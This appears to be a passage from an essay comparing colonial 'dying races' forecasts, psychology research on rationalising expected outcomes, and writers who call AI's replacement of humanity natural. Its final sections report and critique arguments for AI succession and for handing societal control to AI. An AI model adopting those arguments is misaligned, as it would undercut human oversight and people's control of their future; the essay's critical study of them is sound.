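Some Māori feared that the forecast was right and compared their fate to that of the moa, a bird their ancestors had hunted to extinction around the fifteenth century. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events* (Wehi, Cox and colleagues, 2018) examined 657 traditional sayings that mention animals, about 30 of them on moa. The early moa sayings describe the bird, recommend a wood for cooking it or mention its loss. In almost all of those that the researchers date to after 1800, the moa stands for the feared end of the Māori. One is *Ka ngaro ā-moa te iwi nei*, "This tribe will disappear like the moa".

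Tom Roa, a Māori linguist on the team, dated the sayings from their grammar, vocabulary and references to ancestors and events. His colleagues tested him with 200 sentences, half from people born around the 1870s and half from television in 2015, and he assigned 81 per cent to the right period. However, a sentence from a modern news programme is probably easier to date than a five-word proverb. European collectors also wrote down many of the sayings, and may have been quicker to record those that matched their expectations.

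The speakers of these sayings accept the decline and fear the rest of the forecast, without judging it. The sayings also fit the claim about the cause less well than Hochstetter's saying about the rats does, because people, rather than a stronger bird, had killed off the moa.

### Chiri Yukie and the name "vanishing"

Chiri Yukie, an Ainu teenager who had learned her people's songs from her grandmother, wrote out thirteen of them with Japanese translations. In the preface, dated March 1922, she wrote: "The vanishing—that is our name; what a sad name we bear" (English from Chiri and Selden 2016, *The Song the Owl God Himself Sang*). She died that September, hours after she finished editing the collection, which was published in 1923.

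Chiri seems to accept nearly all of the doctrine. She recalls a happy past and describes fields turning into villages, but doesn't name anyone who took the land. The Ainu population was holding steady, so "vanishing" described their way of life and language better than their numbers. But she also hoped that a few strong Ainu would come forward and that her people would one day "keep pace with the advancing world", which is a forecast of survival. She called the possible loss of her ancestors' words "too pitiful and regrettable", so she rejected the doctrine's verdict on her people.

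Strong (2003), in *Whoever Said Springtime was for Blossoms?*, reads the preface as careful persuasion. Chiri knew that Social Darwinists classed the Ainu as inferior, and she needed Japanese readers. Strong finds that 18 of the 22 seasonal images in one long sentence come from classical Japanese poetry. But Chiri begins with winter and summer, the seasons that this poetry valued least, and fills them with bear hunting and sea fishing. A Japanese reader would find the imagery familiar, then notice that it described another people's home.

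Nobody can prove that Chiri intended this, but her position makes it plausible. She worked with Kindaichi, the linguist who thought the Ainu were destined to vanish. In *The Politics of Colonial Translation*, Hirano quotes him comparing the Ainu to late-born children who were still crawling, and urging the young to become "fine Japanese people". Chiri could hardly have attacked colonisation openly in a book that depended on his help. The song she put first is about a family that has become poor and regains its wealth.

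### Asking to be saved

William Cooper, a Yorta Yorta man from the Murray River, moved to Melbourne in 1933 at 72 and began gathering signatures for a petition to King George V. In *William Cooper to the Prime Minister, Joseph Lyons, 23 October 1933*, he asked for help in "preventing the extinction of the Aboriginal Race" and for a member of parliament to represent his people. In another letter of the same date, he pointed out that another part of the empire had acted to preserve "the Eskimo Race". The comparison implied that Aboriginal extinction was not naturally inevitable, because a government could act to prevent it.

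William Cooper's petition to the king blamed Australian governments for taking Aboriginal land and denying Aboriginal people legal status. Monash University's *The petition to the king* explains that Cooper thought he needed permission from the government's protectors before he could take it to the reserves. South Australia let people sign, but Queensland refused. By 1937 Cooper had more than 1,800 signatures, according to History Guild's *William Cooper*. He never received an answer from the palace. Deadly Story's *Uncle William Cooper petitions the King of England for Aboriginal rights* reports that by February 1938 the Australian cabinet had decided not to forward the petition to the king.

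Accepting the danger of extinction was a reasonable tactic for people in Cooper's position. The Cherokee leaders of 1829 could not vote for Congress either, and their readers already believed that Indians were disappearing. Petitioners usually needed a census that somebody else controlled to dispute the forecast with figures. It was easier to agree that their people were in danger and ask a government to protect them, which made the government responsible if it refused. But officials could agree about the danger and choose their own remedy, as when Jackson offered removal as a rescue and Australian protectors offered supervised reserves.

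Other Aboriginal campaigners were tired of asking for protection. On 26 January 1938, while Sydney celebrated 150 years of British settlement, about a hundred Aboriginal people met there for a Day of Mourning. Cooper had promoted the idea, and Jack Patten and William Ferguson of the Aborigines Progressive Association organised the meeting. In their manifesto, Patten and Ferguson told white Australians, "You have almost exterminated our people", but added that "there are enough of us remaining to expose the humbug" of Australia's claim to be humane. They accepted that their people had declined in number and blamed white Australians for it. The meeting called for full citizenship, a demand that assumed Aboriginal people would survive.

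### Increasing the Hawaiian nation

Unlike the Cherokee and Cooper, Hawaiians had a state of their own that other powers recognised. In 1855 King Kamehameha IV told his legislature that every other subject was insignificant beside the fall in population. He and Queen Emma went round Honolulu collecting subscriptions for a hospital, which opened in 1859. King Kalākaua, who came to the throne in 1874, took the motto *Hoʻoulu Lāhui*, "Increase the Nation". His government issued sanitary instructions in Hawaiian, he brought hula back to public ceremonies, and Queen Kapiʻolani founded a maternity home. Kalākaua also looked abroad for settlers related to Hawaiians, though the sugar planters mainly wanted cheap labour.

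With this, the Hawaiian government challenged the forecast of extinction and treated depopulation as a policy problem. Some of its health measures were harsh. From 1866 it exiled people with leprosy to a remote peninsula on Molokai, which separated families and led some patients to hide from doctors.

Despite the programme, the number of Native Hawaiians kept falling until about 1900. By then a group of mostly American and European residents had overthrown the monarchy, and the United States had annexed the islands. The hospital and health rules may have prevented some deaths, but there was no similar population without them for comparison, so the totals cannot show how many.

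### The Māori health reforms

In New Zealand, Māori reformers had more success in getting the colonial government to act, and one of them later tested the forecast with statistics. Āpirana Ngata, Māui Pōmare and Te Rangi Hīroa (Peter Buck) had all attended Te Aute College, an Anglican school for Māori boys. Ngata became a lawyer, while Pōmare studied medicine in the United States and Te Rangi Hīroa studied it in Dunedin. With other former pupils, they campaigned on health, drink and land. They believed the decline was real but that Māori could end it.

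Ngata and Carroll, by then the minister for Māori affairs, helped bring in the Maori Councils Act of 1900. The Act let Māori districts elect councils, which made by-laws on matters such as water, housing and alcohol. Village committees helped enforce them. Pōmare became the government's health officer for Māori in 1901, and Te Rangi Hīroa joined him in 1905. They went from village to village, condemning damp houses and getting people to protect their water and build latrines.

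The work was slow. Buck recalled in his lecture that people had bitterly opposed ventilating the meeting houses, though twenty years later they took it for granted. *Tangi*, the long funeral gatherings, had spread typhoid between villages, so the councils set sanitary rules for them. Buck presented latrines as a return to tradition, noting that the old hill forts had them and that, according to legend, Rupe built the first one in the tenth heaven.

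The reformers also used the law against other Māori. Pōmare wanted action against *tohunga*, traditional healers, because some treated fevers by putting patients in cold water. In 1907 parliament passed an act to suppress the healers, with the Māori members' support. The act did not provide the doctors that many villages would have needed to replace them.

Land was also part of the reform. Buck picked out Waiapu, Ngata's home district on the East Coast. Bad roads kept land buyers away until the Ngāti Porou people had learned sheep farming, and they then refused to sell. Buck thought their prosperity was helping their numbers to grow. This is likely, since Pool and Kukutai found that child deaths rose where Māori lost land, but Buck gave no earlier population count for Waiapu.

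### Te Rangi Hīroa's answer to the forecast

A writer in the Manawatu Times, probably Pōmare, replied to Archdeacon Walsh's 1907 lecture that the British had taken many centuries to reach their present state, whereas Māori had met civilisation "almost at a flash" and needed time to adapt. The writer blamed the speed of the change for the decline, instead of the people's constitution. Fifteen years later Te Rangi Hīroa challenged the forecast that Māori would die out. He used the census returns to refute Walsh, and he also tested Newman's older argument that a people with so few females must die out.

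| Year | Māori females per 1,000 males | European females per 1,000 males |
|---|---|---|
| 1859 | 766 | – |
| 1881 | 809 | – |
| 1891 | 832 | 883 |
| 1901 | 866 | 903 |
| 1911 | 882 | 896 |
| 1921 | 890 | 959 |

The shortage of Māori women was shrinking, and teachers at 102 Native schools counted 921 girls for every 1,000 boys. Some of the improvement may have come from better counting of women. Settlers also had a shortage of women, because more men than women had emigrated, but nobody predicted that settlers would die out.

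Te Rangi Hīroa then looked for evidence against his own side. Some people said only Māori of mixed descent were increasing. The 1916 census put people with one European parent at 12.7 per cent of the Māori population, but it generally counted their children as simply Māori. He had examined 814 men of the Maori Battalion in 1919 and found European ancestry in 48 per cent, and teachers reported it in half of 4,039 pupils. In a smaller group of 1,159 children, those of full Māori descent included only 748 girls per 1,000 boys, compared with 926 among the rest. He called the numbers too small but published them because he thought what they suggested was important. If there were no real difference between the two groups, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fourteen.

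Te Rangi Hīroa therefore expected the Māori to merge with Europeans into "a future type of New-Zealander". This merging would come through marriages people chose, unlike the absorption Neville planned in Western Australia. Te Rangi Hīroa thought the old dances would disappear along with village life, and called this a pity only "from the point of view of sentiment". He was wrong about the dances. Ngata spent much of his later life promoting Māori carving and song, and haka is still performed long after the break-up of the old villages.

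He also answered the claim about causes less fully than he answered the forecast. He rejected any law of extinction, but he partly attributed Māori survival to five centuries in a cool climate, which he said had made them hardier than their "more easy-going" relatives in the tropics. Wallace had used the same argument in 1864 to explain why Europeans would win. His use of it defended the Māori but left the old prediction unanswered for other Polynesians. He was more convincing in his reply to Rivers's theory that peoples die of despair. He agreed that some older Māori had lost hope after the wars, but added, "Fortunately, they produced offspring."

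Te Rangi Hīroa credited the recovery to peace, disease control, and better food and housing. His figures prove that the population grew, but not how much the reforms contributed, since growth had begun before Pōmare took office. New Zealand also did not require Māori to register births and deaths until 1913, so there are no reliable death rates from before the reforms to compare with later ones. The government gave the councils little money and let much of the work lapse after 1909. In 1918 influenza killed Māori at at least seven times the rate of other New Zealanders, so a large gap in health remained despite the reforms.

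## Surveys and experiments on belief in natural or inevitable outcomes

Settlers who wanted Māori land often believed that the Māori were dying out. Historical records can't settle whether the belief made them readier to take the land, or whether wanting the land made them readier to believe. Psychologists have the same difficulty with surveys, because what people expect and what they want tend to match. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) cites three older studies that compared how likely or true people thought something was with how desirable they found it. The average correlations ran from 0.40 to 0.54, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Wishful thinking could produce those figures, but so could people coming to want what they already expect. An experiment can separate the two by changing how likely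 an event looks and then asking people how desirable it would be.

### When an outcome looks likely

In the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, Kay and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a shopping mall and on the Stanford University campus. It opened with a forecast, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1 per cent. Its five versions ranged from an eight-point win for Al Gore to an eight-point win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, on a scale from 1 to 9.

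Republicans rated Bush higher the more likely he seemed to win, and they did the same for Gore, whom they opposed. Democrats' ratings of Gore also rose with his chances. Their ratings of Bush did too, but that trend fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no clear trend. The researchers call it "sour grapes" when people lower their rating of a favourite who seems likely to lose, after the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes she can't reach are sour. They call it a "sweet lemon" when people raise their rating of a candidate they oppose who seems likely to win.

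The forecast had a modest effect. The study's test statistics imply that party explained more than ten times as much of the variation in the ratings as the forecast did. People also learned from the forecast what other voters thought, so some may simply have agreed with the majority.

A second experiment removed that problem. The researchers told each of 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. Some students read about a rise and others about a cut, and the change was either small or "very large". Students found a large rise less undesirable when it seemed more likely, and a large cut less desirable when it seemed less likely. The odds did not affect how they rated small changes.

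The students still preferred fee cuts to fee rises, but those who expected a large rise had become more resigned to it. Their resignation is closer to the sadness in the Marlborough Times over the Māori census than to Herbert Spencer's belief that progress required such losses. Only about 17 students read each of the twelve versions. Students who read that a large rise was very likely may also have concluded that the university badly needed the money, which would be a reason to object less.

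Earlier attempts to find the effect had mixed results. McGuire and McGuire found no sign of it in 1991. Kay and colleagues suggest that the events in that study, such as more expensive tickets for sports matches, mattered too little to the people judging them. Pyszczynski found in 1982 that people valued a lottery prize more when they thought they were likely to win it, but only if the prize was large. The fee experiment supports the idea that people need to care about an outcome before they rationalise it, though the team that proposed this explanation also ran the experiment.

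Other theories predict the opposite reaction. People may value something more when they are about to lose it, or dread a bad event more as it becomes more likely. The Cherokee leaders and William Cooper responded to the forecast of extinction in roughly this way, treating the danger as a reason to demand help. They had far more at stake than any student, so on the researchers' account they should have been strongly inclined to accept it. But people who had accepted the forecast were unlikely to write petitions, and they left fewer records.

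### After a change takes effect

*Inaugurating Rationalization*, by the psychologist Kristin Laurin (2018), reports three field studies that compared attitudes just before and just after a real change. The changes were a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people rationalised the new situation more in the days after it began than before. Laurin had registered the plan for one of the studies in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it favours the hypothesis.

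Everybody already knew that Trump had won the election, so the shift at his inauguration can't have come from learning the result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin thinks that people do more "twisting our perceptions" to feel better once an expected event happens than while they wait for it. People also had only a few days to discover that a ban was less of a nuisance than they had feared.

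If the same holds for larger matters, land that settlers had already fenced and ploughed would do more to make people accept extinction than a forecast of it would. This fits the experience of the British humanitarians, who found it easier to argue that extinction was preventable before colonists arrived than after. It would also mean that historians who look only at predictions miss part of how people came to accept extinction.

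The effect differs from issue to issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, while the court's ruling for same-sex marriage produced a smaller shift. Many other things can change people's minds in a year, so these cases are weaker evidence than Laurin's comparisons over a few days.

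### From tuition fees to extinction

None of these studies asked people to accept anyone's death. A student who faces higher fees can borrow, and a voter who dislikes a president can vote again in four years, so adjusting to the outcome is often sensible. The experiments measured ratings on a form, which participants could provide without giving anything up. They don't show that people who became more resigned would refuse to sign a petition, let alone help drive a family off its land.

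The people in the 2002 experiments also read a single forecast and answered straight away, while colonists encountered the dying races doctrine for decades in newspapers, poems, sermons and scientific journals. Repetition might have strengthened the effect, or people might have stopped noticing the claim. The experiments didn't present any outcome as inevitable, since the students never saw a chance above 80 per cent and the voters read about a fairly close race.

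Researchers could use the same design for AI by giving participants different expert estimates of the chance that AI will replace humanity, then asking how bad that would be. All the participants would belong to the group at risk, unlike settlers reading about the Māori. The fee experiment gives some reason to expect that people would judge replacement less harshly if it seemed more likely. But the students expected to be around to adjust to the higher fees, so their responses are a weak guide to how people would judge their own replacement.

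### Natural causes and blame

The doctrine predicted extinction and attributed it to natural causes. Believing that an outcome has a natural cause can change how people judge it, even if they have no idea how likely it is. *Biological Conceptions of Race and the Motivation to Cross Racial Boundaries* (Williams and Eberhardt, 2008) reports two studies in which people who thought of race as biologically determined were more accepting of racial inequality. Prejudice did not generally account for the difference. In three further studies, people who held this view were also less interested in getting to know members of other races.

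Experiments on mental illness have had more mixed results. Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener (2013), in *The "Side Effects" of Medicalization*, pooled 28 of them. People who read a biological or genetic explanation of a disorder blamed sufferers less but were more pessimistic about their recovery. Both effects were fairly small, at about a third and a quarter of a standard deviation respectively.

Writers on dying races often combined the same two attitudes, pitying a people while assuming that nothing could save it. In the illness experiments, a natural explanation excused the person who was ill, but in the colonies it also excused the colonists who had taken the land. Studies of depression or schizophrenia usually don't involve anyone else who could be excused in this way.

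### What Americans believe about Native Americans now

Some people still believe parts of the doctrine that the facts no longer support. Reclaiming Native Truth, a project led by Native Americans, studied how other Americans see them. Its *Research Findings* (2018) covers 28 focus groups held in 2017 with 200 people across the country. The participants largely believed that the Native population was declining, although it had been growing for more than a century. Focus groups are too small to show how common a belief is, but this one came up often enough for the researchers to list it as their first finding.

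That September the project also surveyed 3,200 adults. Of these, 59 per cent agreed that the United States was guilty of genocide against Native Americans, so most thought that someone was to blame. But only 36 per cent thought that Native Americans now face "a great deal" or "a lot" of discrimination. In the focus groups and online, many people accepted that Native Americans had been wronged, but assumed that the injustices had ended in the nineteenth century and thought of the victims as people of the past.

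The Women's Media Center's *Research reveals media role in stereotypes about Native Americans* (2018), by the Cherokee writer Rebecca Nagle, reported that 40 per cent of respondents in the same project did not think Native people still exist. Newspapers and bloggers repeated the figure. For *Do 40 Percent of People Think Native Americans Don’t Exist?*, Benjamin Radford searched the project's report and could not find it. A reporter who had used it in a headline told him that it came from Nagle, who did not answer Radford's question. The figure is not usable evidence until somebody produces the survey question behind it.

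Radford went too far in concluding that no significant number of Americans hold this belief, because a missing source doesn't prove a claim false. Davis-Delano, Galliher and Gone provide better evidence in *Absence makes the heart grow colder* (2024). They asked 903 White Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "There are no real Native Americans around anymore". The average was 1.82 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Most respondents rejected the idea, at least when asked directly.

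Those who rejected it less firmly also gave less support to Native nations' right to govern themselves (a correlation of −0.28) and to the government's treaty duties towards them (−0.32). These moderate correlations held after the researchers allowed for age, education, politics and close relationships with Native people. Causation could run in either direction, because people who dislike treaty obligations have a reason to think that the Native people they are owed to have gone.

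Davis-Delano and colleagues suspected that people believe Native Americans belong to the past because they seldom see living ones in the media or at school. The typical participant knew nothing about any of five well-known Native Americans, including the novelist Louise Erdrich and the politician Deb Haaland. But this ignorance had almost no direct connection with support for self-government, and only a tiny indirect effect through the belief. The researchers also describe an experiment by Orr, Sharratt and Iqbal (2019), in which people who read a news story about a tribe that used household appliances and spoke English were less likely to consider the tribe authentic or deserving of extra resources. The New England historians whom Jean O'Brien studied had judged Indians by the same standard.

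American schools have helped to present Native Americans as people of the past. *Manifesting destiny* (Shear, Knowles and colleagues, 2015) examined the school history standards of all 50 states and Washington, D.C. About 87 per cent of the standards that mention Indigenous peoples dealt with the time before 1900, as Sarah Shear explained in an interview with Learning for Justice, *How State Standards Represent Indigenous Peoples*. Writers often misstate this figure. Ms. Magazine's *Where Are the Voices of Indigenous Peoples in the Thanksgiving Story?* (2022), for example, applies it to "the standards" in general.

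Some imbalance is expected, since nearly four-fifths of the years between Columbus and the study fell before 1900. The story in the standards is more revealing than the percentage. Shear describes Native Americans appearing first as friends of the settlers and then as obstacles to expansion, before giving way to white progress and dropping out of the course. The standards date from 2011 to 2013, and some states have since changed their requirements. Standards also set out what schools should cover, which is not always what teachers teach.

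One of Reclaiming Native Truth's own experiments complicates the idea that people withdraw support because they think a people has vanished. Stephanie Fryberg, a Tulalip psychologist, and her team gave 3,802 people different kinds of information about Native Americans. Current census figures and examples of success made people less likely to agree that few Native people are left, while facts about history, poverty or systemic oppression made them more likely to agree.

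Yet only the facts about oppression significantly raised support for tribal self-government, for dropping Native-themed sports mascots and for giving Native communities more resources. If the belief that few Native people remain were the main obstacle to support, these facts should have lowered support. Learning who caused the harm seems to have affected support more than the impression that the victims were nearly gone.

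## Writers who call the replacement of humanity by AI natural

Some writers on artificial intelligence forecast for all of humanity what Buller forecast for the Māori. They can't point to a decline, since the human population is more than 8 billion and still growing. Most of them make a forecast, name a cause and give a verdict, but an argument for one of these often doesn't support the others. The idea is older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in colonial New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving and would succeed humans as the rulers of the earth.

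### Competitors and children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked the idea out in most detail. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that cultural change would sweep humanity aside and that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would replace it. He reasoned that humans pass on information through their genes and through culture, which includes books, tools and computers. Culture changes much faster than genes, but so far it has depended on human bodies and brains. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture will no longer depend on people, and human DNA will have "lost the evolutionary race to a new kind of competition".

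In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted that general-purpose robots with the brainpower of reptiles would arrive between 2000 and 2010, and robots that reason like humans between 2030 and 2040. The first stage was late, since nobody was selling a general-purpose household robot in 2010. Moravec expected robots to take over all the work and voters to tax the robot companies so that everybody could live on a pension. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

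In Moravec's scenario, anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to give up the legal status of a human and leave Earth. In space, former humans would live among robot companies that had escaped human control, and whoever fell behind would probably be eaten. Moravec thought that humans who stayed on Earth too long before converting might usually be eaten too. He wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter" however carefully these beings planned.

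In *Robot* (1998), Moravec supported the forecast with an analogy much like the displacement one. When a land bridge joined the Americas, he wrote, mammals from the north wiped out almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argued, robots would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of land and energy until people could not afford to live. The real exchange of animals took far longer and was less one-sided. Opossums still flourish in South America, and one species has spread as far as Canada. Moravec added that people don't live in a completely free market, because governments can tax the robots.

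In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he also described the machines as children, saying that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation means the extinction of its parents. He said that progress "is inflicted on people" just as evolution is, but also that nobody would force it on them. People would choose to buy a robot that cleaned the house, later one that learned, and later still one that claimed to be conscious.

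Both statements can be true if many free choices add up to a result that nobody chose. But laws can change what people buy and what companies may sell, as Moravec assumes in his pension scheme, and calling the result evolution hides this. Moravec didn't always hide it. He wrote at the end of *Mind Children* that people can now use their foresight to guide evolution.

Moravec compares machines to a competing species when he predicts that they will replace people, and to children when he argues that this is acceptable. The comparisons are hard to reconcile, because if the machines will take the land and energy that people need to live, people have little reason to be comforted by thinking of them as their children.

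### The next step of the universe

The evidence for Google co-founder Larry Page's view is second-hand. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* essay that draws on the physicist Max Tegmark's memory of a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk. Tegmark recalled Page arguing there that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". As quoted, Page was predicting digital life, giving nature as its cause, and approving of it.

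Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) adds that Page accused Musk of "speciesism", meaning an unfair preference for one's own species. Tegmark campaigns against the dangers of AI, and Musk later helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, so neither is a neutral witness. Their accounts agree on the main point, but Page may not have used the exact words reported.

Richard Sutton has argued for a similar view in public and at length. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his part in developing reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

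1. No government or shared view of how to run the world directs humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument. But the first step is a political fact that could change if the main powers signed and enforced a treaty, and Sutton gave no reason why they never could.

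The fourth step is also open to doubt. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and the few who do control them are not obviously the cleverest. In his defence, the gap between humans and a superintelligence might matter far more than the gaps between humans, just as humans have much more power than chimpanzees. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton made the same argument in Shanghai that month, describing the fourth step as a "natural flow of power to the most intelligent agents".

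Sutton describes the replacement of humanity by AI as a stage in the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He argues that humans and other living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designers understand what they make and can therefore improve it. Patel replied that people do not fully understand today's AI systems.

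Stars formed from dust without anyone deciding that they should, but design requires a designer. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton has started a company in Toronto to develop agents that learn for themselves. He is therefore working to bring about the event he forecasts. He may sincerely believe that it is inevitable, but that word leaves out his own part in causing it.

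Sutton's verdict has, if anything, become more favorable. In *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in Los Angeles that February, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He wrote in his abstract that, in that case, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He offers the forecast as the reason for the verdict, but it is a poor reason, because everybody's death is inevitable too and few people conclude that they should be proud of it.

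He gives better reasons elsewhere. *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), an NUS News report on his lecture in Singapore, quotes him as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He fears that whoever held such control would abuse it, and that it would stifle cooperation, which he thinks is the source of all good things. In the same lecture he said superintelligent agents were still several decades away.

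Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". But if the change is inevitable, it seems people could choose only when to accept it and on what terms. Sutton doesn't say what should happen to those who refuse.

### From thermodynamics to duty

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022, whose supporters want people to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, first wrote under the name Based Beff Jezos. He appeals to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and especially to the work of the physicist Jeremy England. England argued that a group of atoms driven by a steady source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and give off more of that energy. Verdon sees life, intelligence and markets as successive examples of this tendency, each using more energy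 than the last, and expects AI to continue it.

Vox quotes Verdon as calling e/acc a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He has also written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning living tissue. Verdon gives a more fundamental cause than any other writer considered here, but physics can't establish that the outcome is good. A forest fire also gives off energy faster than a forest does, and that doesn't make the fire better. It is also unclear why a movement would be needed if the universe favoured AI as strongly as Verdon believes.

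Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, relies much less on inevitability. In 2025 he held meetings about what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. A Vox reporter attended the meeting at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to carry it. He asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it much further and have better experiences than any human can imagine.

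In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026), who writes about AI, describes Faggella as believing in a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to think that humanity was a stepping stone, but now disagrees. A duty makes sense only if people could do otherwise, so Faggella has to treat the outcome as partly a human choice. The word "worthy" also implies that a successor might be unworthy, as an AI would be if it replaced humanity without being conscious, because it would put out the flame he wants to preserve.

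Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, makes nearly the opposite case. It builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. In 2025 its founders published *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, an essay defending technological determinism, the view that people can hardly alter the course of technology. They pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery independently, and that civilisations with no contact developed similar tools. They argued that somebody will build AI that replaces workers because it will be worth more than AI that only assists them, and that the only real choice is whether to build it sooner or later.

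Mechanize's essay forecasts the end of human labour, not the end of humans. The company welcomes this because it expects automation to make people much richer, but it also sells the automation it calls unavoidable. Independent discovery is good evidence that somebody will find out how to make a thing, but weaker evidence about how widely people will use it. Biologists have known how to clone mammals since the 1990s, but many countries have banned cloning babies, and there is no confirmed case of anyone doing it. Mechanize's best reply is that replacing workers would be far more profitable than cloning babies, which is true.

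| Writer | Forecast | Cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Machines outcompete humans, who retire, join them or disappear | Evolution, working through culture and the market | Good, because the machines are humanity's children |
| Page, as Tegmark recalled him | Digital life comes next | Cosmic evolution | Desirable |
| Sutton | AI or augmented humans take power | Humanity has no common direction, and power follows intelligence | People should be proud of it |
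| Verdon | Intelligence spreads beyond living bodies | Thermodynamics | Good, so people should speed it up |
| Faggella | AI could surpass humans as a carrier of consciousness | Partly human choice | Good if the successor is worthy |
| Mechanize | AI takes over all work | Economic pressure and a fixed path of discovery | Good, because people will be richer |

### Why anyone would welcome a successor

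The most serious argument is that digital minds could matter morally. Most people think that pain matters whoever feels it, and that a person's worth does not depend on race or sex. If moral worth depends on the capacity to feel, think and care, it shouldn't matter whether a mind runs on brain cells or computer chips. An AI with those capacities would have its own interests, and owning it would be a form of slavery. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton argued it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves.

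This is a good argument for treating conscious machines well, if there are any, but it doesn't show that they should replace anybody. When a country frees its slaves or gives women the vote, the people who already had rights don't have to leave. To conclude that AI should replace humanity, a successionist must add that the universe should contain as much value as possible, and that AI would produce more of it with the resources humans are using. Sutton's version is conditional. Landymore reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal* that humanity's end would be acceptable "if it was really true" that humans were holding the universe back.

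Another argument is that AI systems would be humanity's descendants, not its conquerors. Over a million years, humans would evolve or change themselves with technology anyway, and most species eventually die out. On this view, people already accept that their grandchildren will inherit the world, even though they will be strangers with unfamiliar values. AI systems also learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they inherit human culture in a fairly literal sense. At the New York meeting, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that the human spirit would survive in this way even if no humans did. "So on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it," he said.

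Sutton compares AI systems to children. He asked the *Wall Street Journal* whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified.

Patel answered that kinship isn't enough reason to hand over power. Nazis were human, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would not happily hand power to it. He thought people should try to give AI good values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. The comparison of AI to children leaves out that children normally grow up while their parents are alive and don't need them to die early, so it supports passing the world on gradually much better than it supports human extinction.

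Shapiro also thinks part of the case for replacement is hard to refute. He writes that unless humans have souls or some other non-physical gift, no law of science or engineering keeps them ahead of machines. This supports the forecast that AI will become more capable than people, but it doesn't settle whether people should then give way.

### Losing control and dying out

Humanity could lose control of its future without dying out. In what people in AI circles call "handover", humans would go on living, perhaps very comfortably, while an AI decided the direction of society. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) treats supporting handover as separate from welcoming extinction, and much more common. Teslo quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that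 its aims were good.

The usual argument for handing control to AI starts from self-driving cars. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters say people should drive much less once statistics show that cars drive themselves more safely. They apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters, and conclude that keeping humans in charge would become irrational or even unethical. But a self-driving car still goes where the passenger asks, whereas an AI that governed society would also decide which goals society pursues.

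In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to take over from the human species. They hope to become those posthumans by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres criticizes both them and the successionists, and objects that the word "successionism" hides how much the two groups share, since either plan could end the species as it now exists. Those who hope to transform themselves would, by their own account, at least survive, although a biologist at the New York meeting expected only a select group to make the transition.

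On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took the post as a call to replace humans. Teslo thought that Musk, who once argued against Page, had come to accept the idea. But Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards, and he has also backed brain implants to help humans keep up with AI.

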